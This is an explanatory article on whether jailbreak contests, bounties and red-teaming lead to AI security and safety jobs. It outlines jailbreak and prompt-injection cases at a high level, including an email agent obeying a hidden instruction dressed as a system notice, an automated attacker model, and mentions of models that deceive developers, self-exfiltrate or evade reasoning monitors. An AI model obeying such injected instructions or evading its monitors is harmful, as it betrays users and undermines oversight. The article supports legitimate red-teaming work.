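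An acknowledgement by name from the company whose system the tester broke is stronger evidence than a rank, partly because it is rare. Anthropic's announcement names the winners and distinguishes the universal jailbreak from the borderline one, so an employer can see what each person achieved. HackerOne also quoted Asanova by name and online handle, so readers can connect the prize to her other public work.

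A write-up can show how somebody thinks, which a rank or an acknowledgement can't. In his interview with Gray Swan, Bettridge says his usual method had worked on every model in one challenge except those based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He changed the wording for hours, then gave up on the approach and started again with a small, harmless test of how the model interpreted his text. Ten minutes later he had a working attack. The leaderboard counts this as one of 924 breaks, but his account is evidence that he can recognise a dead end and design an experiment to get out of it, which is close to what an employer would want to know. The usual contest rules allow such write-ups after the 30-day wait.

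Gray Swan also contacts three to five referees before it makes an offer. Contestants can find referees through paid contracts, but not through an anonymous username on a leaderboard. Trajectory Labs lists "strong references for future roles in AI safety" among the benefits of both its posts. A short contract may therefore do more for a career than several good contest results, because somebody in the industry has seen the person meet deadlines, write reports and deal with a client.

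### Secrecy and unanswered reports

Testers often can't publish their most advanced work. OpenAI's Bio Bounty requires an NDA, so someone could win $50,000 there and be unable to publish anything about how they did it. Gray Swan's private arenas, where vetted testers sometimes attack models without the usual safeguards, also require an NDA, according to Kahn. Work in an open contest is easier to discuss afterwards, though the private work may be harder and more relevant to a laboratory.

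A reference can partly make up for having to keep findings confidential. If the contract allows it and the manager is willing, a manager may be able to confirm that a tester was excellent without revealing what they found. Before signing, a tester who hopes to build a career would do well to ask whether they may name the programme on a CV, whether the company credits people publicly, and who there would give them a reference. Anthropic's security bounty is more helpful than most because it offers named credit.

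A report that the company ignores may be worth even less. In *Anthropic* (2026), an article published on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr on 5 December, a researcher complains that this happened to him. In July, he and collaborators from the CERT security group at Carnegie Mellon University had described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them as "resolved". He says that he tried one of them, which he calls Inception, again a few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, and that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude. He also says that Anthropic did not answer his emails.

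The article is second-hand and carries the byline "newsbot", so it needs checking. It links to a piece in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and AInauten's summary of that piece, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, identifies the researcher as Dave Kuszmar. In April 2025 CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon that publishes notices about security flaws, listed Claude among eight AI products affected by Inception. The notice independently supports the claim that the jailbreak once worked on Claude. The claims that it still worked in late 2026 and that Anthropic ignored the emails rest on Kuszmar's account alone. Anthropic had not replied publicly by the day of the article, but that is too soon to read much into its silence.

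Even if Kuszmar turns out to be wrong about the retest, his case suggests that it is useful for a finder to be credited in a public notice from a body such as CERT/CC. An employer can look up that notice whether or not the company ever replies, but can learn very little from a private message marking a report as "resolved" and nothing from an unanswered email.

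## How much does this work count toward AI safety roles?

The jobs compared so far are mainly AI security roles, which involve protecting AI systems against attack and misuse. AI safety researchers study how to measure, prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including harm from the systems' own aims. Job titles don't separate the two neatly, because research teams also do red teaming. The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a general call for applicants, lists three groups in the institute's red team. The misuse group attacks the safeguards that stop people from getting dangerous help. The alignment group looks for models that deceive their developers, sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of their developers' control. The control group tests the measures meant to contain a model that behaves this way. Jailbreak contests are closest to the misuse group's work.

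### What research teams ask for

Two Anthropic job advertisements show that neighbouring teams can value the same experience differently. The minimum qualifications for *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), a security job, include experience of jailbreaking models and a public body of work, such as blog posts or disclosed bounty reports. *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* is a research job on a related team. The listed criteria include a record of independently taking vague problems to concrete results, but jailbreak research appears only among the extras.

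Most other research teams' advertisements follow the second pattern. These include Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* and *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*, OpenAI's *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming*, and the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*. The exception is *Jailbreaking Lead (Red Team)*, from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI.

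| Post | Annual pay | Main requirements | Weight given to jailbreaks, bounties and contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Safeguards red team (security) | $320,000–405,000 | Security testing, web security tools, automation | Jailbreaking experience and public work required |
| Anthropic, Safeguards Labs | $350,000–850,000 | Independently led research, Python | Jailbreak research a plus |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team, cyber | $320,000–850,000 | Deep security expertise, research on AI agents | Record in bounties and hacking contests a plus |
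| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team, emerging risks | $320,000–850,000 | Experience of creating a research programme | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, automated red teaming | $295,000–445,000 | Reproducible experiments, automation at scale | Red teaming "nice to have" |
| AI Security Institute, misuse | £65,000–145,000 | Research on language models, peer-reviewed papers, research code | Red teaming a plus |
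| *Jailbreaking Lead (Red Team)*, FAR.AI | $170,000–250,000 | Universal or near-universal jailbreak of a leading model | Essential |

The institute presents its criteria as examples of useful expertise, and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they lack some of the listed qualifications. A strong contestant without a published paper could therefore apply, but would be competing with people who have already done the kind of work the job involves.

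The name "Frontier Red Team" may also mislead contestants, because the team mostly measures what models can do, and getting past a filter is at most a small part of that. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025), written by a team member in February 2025, described the people the team needed. Some would build evaluations and the sealed environments to run them in safely. Others would work out how a model could cause a catastrophe in a field such as biology, then run large experiments to see whether it had the necessary abilities.

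FAR.AI's post is the best evidence that jailbreaking alone can lead to a job at a safety organisation. The person hired will spend 50–70% of their time breaking models, and published research is only "nice to have". FAR.AI also accepts a private track record, which helps people whose best work is under an NDA. But this is a senior post, and candidates must have both invented new classes of attack and personally developed a universal or near-universal jailbreak. Very few contestants would qualify, since nobody produced a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's 2024 bounty and only one team did in the public challenge that followed.

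### Fellowships

Fellowships are a more realistic target for most newcomers. Anthropic's programme gives fellows four months of funding and a mentor for a research project that should lead to a public output, usually a paper. Anthropic offered fellows in the 2026 cohorts $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. The programme doesn't require a PhD, published papers or earlier machine-learning experience. According to the USC Viterbi engineering school's careers page (2026), the main technical requirement is strong Python. The page lists separate safety and security tracks for January 2027.

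A bounty record counts for more on Anthropic's security track than on its safety track. Anthropic's advertisement for the security track listed bug bounty awards and reported CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software flaws) among the strengths of a good candidate. The list for the safety track, which The Rundown AI reproduces on its jobs board, includes machine-learning research, work with language models and open-source contributions, but no bounties or contests. Applicants to the security track still face technical assessments and a research discussion, so an award may help them get an interview but won't be enough to pass it.

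More than 200 fellows have taken part in the programme since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work at Anthropic full-time. An earlier advertisement said over 40% had received an offer, which is consistent if some turned it down. No contest organiser has published a comparable figure. However, the fellows had already passed a demanding selection process, so many might have found research jobs anyway.

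One fellow's project started from jailbreaks, the same material that contestants produce. The fellow developed a way to block whole classes of dangerous jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic calls this work a key component of the safeguards it later deployed. The project was research because the fellow worked out what the jailbreaks had in common and built a defence that also stopped attacks nobody had tried yet.

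### What hiring managers and advisers say

Few people who hire safety researchers have said publicly what they think of contest results, but some have described other tests. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, reports in its guide *AI safety technical research* that Google DeepMind's safety team would probably interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, fix a very serious bug in a major machine-learning library. Both tests are about building something that works. They predate AI agents that can do much of this work, so employers may set the bar differently now.

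80,000 Hours' guide to security careers, *AI security*, is more favourable to red-teamers. It lists red teaming among the especially valuable skills and says people who can red-team complicated systems are well placed to help. But it means experienced security professionals, because it considers AI much easier to learn than security. For people early in their careers, it recommends developing expertise in one subfield, joining a research fellowship or working with a leading academic group. It doesn't mention contests or bounties as a way in.

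Other endorsements are weaker. An effective altruism opportunities board lists the contract job at Trajectory Labs under AI safety and labels it both career capital and a way to test one's fit. This shows that people in the field consider the work relevant, but not that a research team would hire someone for having done it. Participants' own accounts don't show that either. In *My First AI Red Team*, Shiv (2026) describes entering a Gray Swan event with no red-teaming experience, which confirms that beginners can take part. The main evidence therefore has to be what employers ask for.

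### Does testing safeguards count as safety work?

AI labs use what outside testers find. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that outside red teaming feeds into OpenAI's risk assessments and helps the company create automated evaluations. The AI Security Institute passes its misuse findings to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to inform their deployment decisions. Testing whether a safeguard holds is safety work if that safeguard is part of a company's case for releasing a model.

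An individual tester may have contributed very little, because hundreds of people can attack the same safeguard and the company may learn most of what it needs from a few of them. Candidates can make a better case by describing the flaw they found and what the company changed as a result, where confidentiality allows.

Researchers also use contest data in published studies, including those by Dziemian and colleagues and by CAISI. But contestants whose attacks appear in a dataset have supplied material for someone else's analysis, and the institute asks for publications because it wants people who can do the analysis themselves.

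Perhaps the best argument for the contests is that somebody without a degree or contacts can enter and get a result that an employer can check. Some research employers are willing to overlook a lack of credentials. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, accepts practical experience in place of academic qualifications for a security research post. But applicants for that post must also be able to turn realistic threats into testable hypotheses, which a leaderboard doesn't show.

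A more serious doubt is that contests mostly concern misuse, whereas many safety researchers worry about what a model might do for reasons of its own. In a prompt injection contest, the hostile intent comes from the contestant, even when the agent conceals what it has done. Successful injections therefore can't show whether an agent ever hides its actions when nobody has told it to, which is what a researcher studying deception would want to know.

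Safety research has always been wider than the study of models' aims. 80,000 Hours includes work against misuse in its list of safety approaches. According to Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, the team that studies how to control untrustworthy models also works on defences against jailbreaks. The methods carry over too. OpenAI's automated red-teaming researcher will look for both jailbreaks of its classifiers and ways a model could evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning. Both tasks involve attacking a defence to see where it fails.

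A tester who wants to move into alignment will still need new evidence of research ability. Built In's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a copy of a job advertisement for the institute's alignment group, requires a substantial completed research project. The project must include designing and analyzing experiments on leading models, but it can be in security, so a tester could meet this requirement by developing a contest finding into a proper study.

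Taking a long time to reach a high rank doesn't count against a candidate, because persistence is useful in research and FAR.AI asks for "relentlessness". But a few hundred hours on a leaderboard may move someone up several places, while the same time might be enough to reproduce a paper or run a small study, which is much closer to what research teams ask for.

### A contest entry that resembled research

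Most contests reward finding a flaw more than explaining it. Entrants in the Generative Red Team challenge, held at the hacking convention DEF CON in August 2024, had to do more than find a flaw. The prize for best single submission went to an employee of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and CSET published the winner's account.

Contestants attacked OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and received its model card, a document describing its strengths and weaknesses. The card included statistical claims, for example that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Because such a claim allows for some bad answers, a single one doesn't contradict it. Contestants had to show that the model failed more often than the stated rate, or in a way the card didn't cover.

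The winner began with an ordinary jailbreak that got past the guardrails by switching between languages and formats. The judges suggested improvements, and the winner added some statistics and earned a first bounty. On the second day, the organisers introduced a harder tier that required a substantial flaw and hundreds of samples. They wanted so many because results from a small sample can easily be due to chance. If a model refuses 95% of toxic questions on average, it will still answer two or more out of 20 about a quarter of the time, but it will answer 20 or more out of 200 less than 1% of the time.

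After talking to an organiser, the winner realised that the real target was the model card, which didn't cover whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice. The winner first got the model to agree with common legal fallacies, but somebody had to read each answer closely to check that it was wrong. Asking for help with laws that don't exist was much better, because any summary of such a law had to be false, which made the answers easy to grade. For example, when the winner asked about an invented Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", OLMo gave a bill number and a summary.

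The winner submitted eight prompts with success rates for each, then wrote twelve more because the judges asked for 20. As a result, the organisers added a warning to the card that the model may accidentally give professional advice and cannot replace a qualified professional.

The entry tested a general claim, measured how often the failure occurred and changed what users were told about the model. The winner didn't investigate why OLMo invented laws or test a way to stop it, so the study was incomplete. Unlike a typical beginner, the winner already worked on AI policy and had a good sense of which failures would matter. OLMo was also less advanced than GPT-4.

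### Turning a jailbreak into an experiment

A contestant can also turn an ordinary finding into an experiment. Suppose they discover that an email agent obeys a hidden instruction laid out like a system notice. A leaderboard would count that as one break. An experiment would need a hypothesis, such as that the agent obeys because of the layout rather than the wording.

The contestant also needs a baseline, here the same instruction written as an ordinary sentence. Suppose that in 100 runs of each version, the notice succeeds 31 times and the sentence four times. The difference is 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten points, so the layout clearly matters. If the two versions had succeeded equally often, the hypothesis would have been wrong, and the contestant would have avoided building a defence against the wrong thing.

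The last step is to test a fix, perhaps a filter that strips this kind of layout from incoming email. The contestant should try it on attacks they didn't use to design it, because a filter can easily block the attacks it was designed around and miss all others. They also need to count how many harmless emails the agent now handles badly. Even if no attack succeeds in 20 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. It takes about 300 runs without a success to bring that limit down to 1%.

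This work takes some programming, because running hundreds of trials by hand would be tedious. DEF CON contestants could submit their entries through Inspect, a testing framework from the AI Security Institute, and the winner thought its automatic testing was a huge help to anyone who learned to use it. The institute also gives Inspect as an example of the tools its misuse researchers should know. The same skills are useful in security roles. For its cyber red-team role, OpenAI wants repeatable measurements and "statistically grounded analysis".

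### Is automation removing the entry-level work?

A beginner may be learning to attack models by hand when a model can already do it better. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red earned a reward for making a defending model fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

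OpenAI then tested GPT-Red in a copy of the environments from Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of attempts each side made. Part of GPT-Red's lead may come from making more attempts, but that hardly matters to a company that wants as many good attacks as possible.

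People may not keep the creative part of the work, since an early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. At that rate, an attacker as good as GPT-Red would need about 2,000 attempts for each success. A beginner who starts with a target like that will probably learn very little.

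Companies are still paying people to do this work. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red. Three months after the announcement, other AI companies funded Gray Swan's $300,000 contest. Gray Swan's Fredrikson attributes the shrinking pool of testers to the growing technical difficulty of the work rather than to automation. The Arena's community has not lost members, but he told Kahn that it "definitely would be shrinking" without a lot of effort from Gray Swan.

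A shortage of skilled testers helps people who already have the skills, but it doesn't create openings for beginners. Fredrikson may well be right that a non-technical undergraduate can still become competent at finding attacks by hand, but that skill is worth less when a lab can generate attacks in bulk.

OpenAI has already automated much of the manual search for prompt injections, but people still have to decide what an automated attacker should attempt and what counts as success, as OpenAI did for each of GPT-Red's training environments. They also have to judge which findings matter and get them fixed. OpenAI is recruiting for that work, and the AI Security Institute wants its misuse researchers to build automated attacks as well as test safeguards. Beginners would therefore do well to learn scripting and measurement early.
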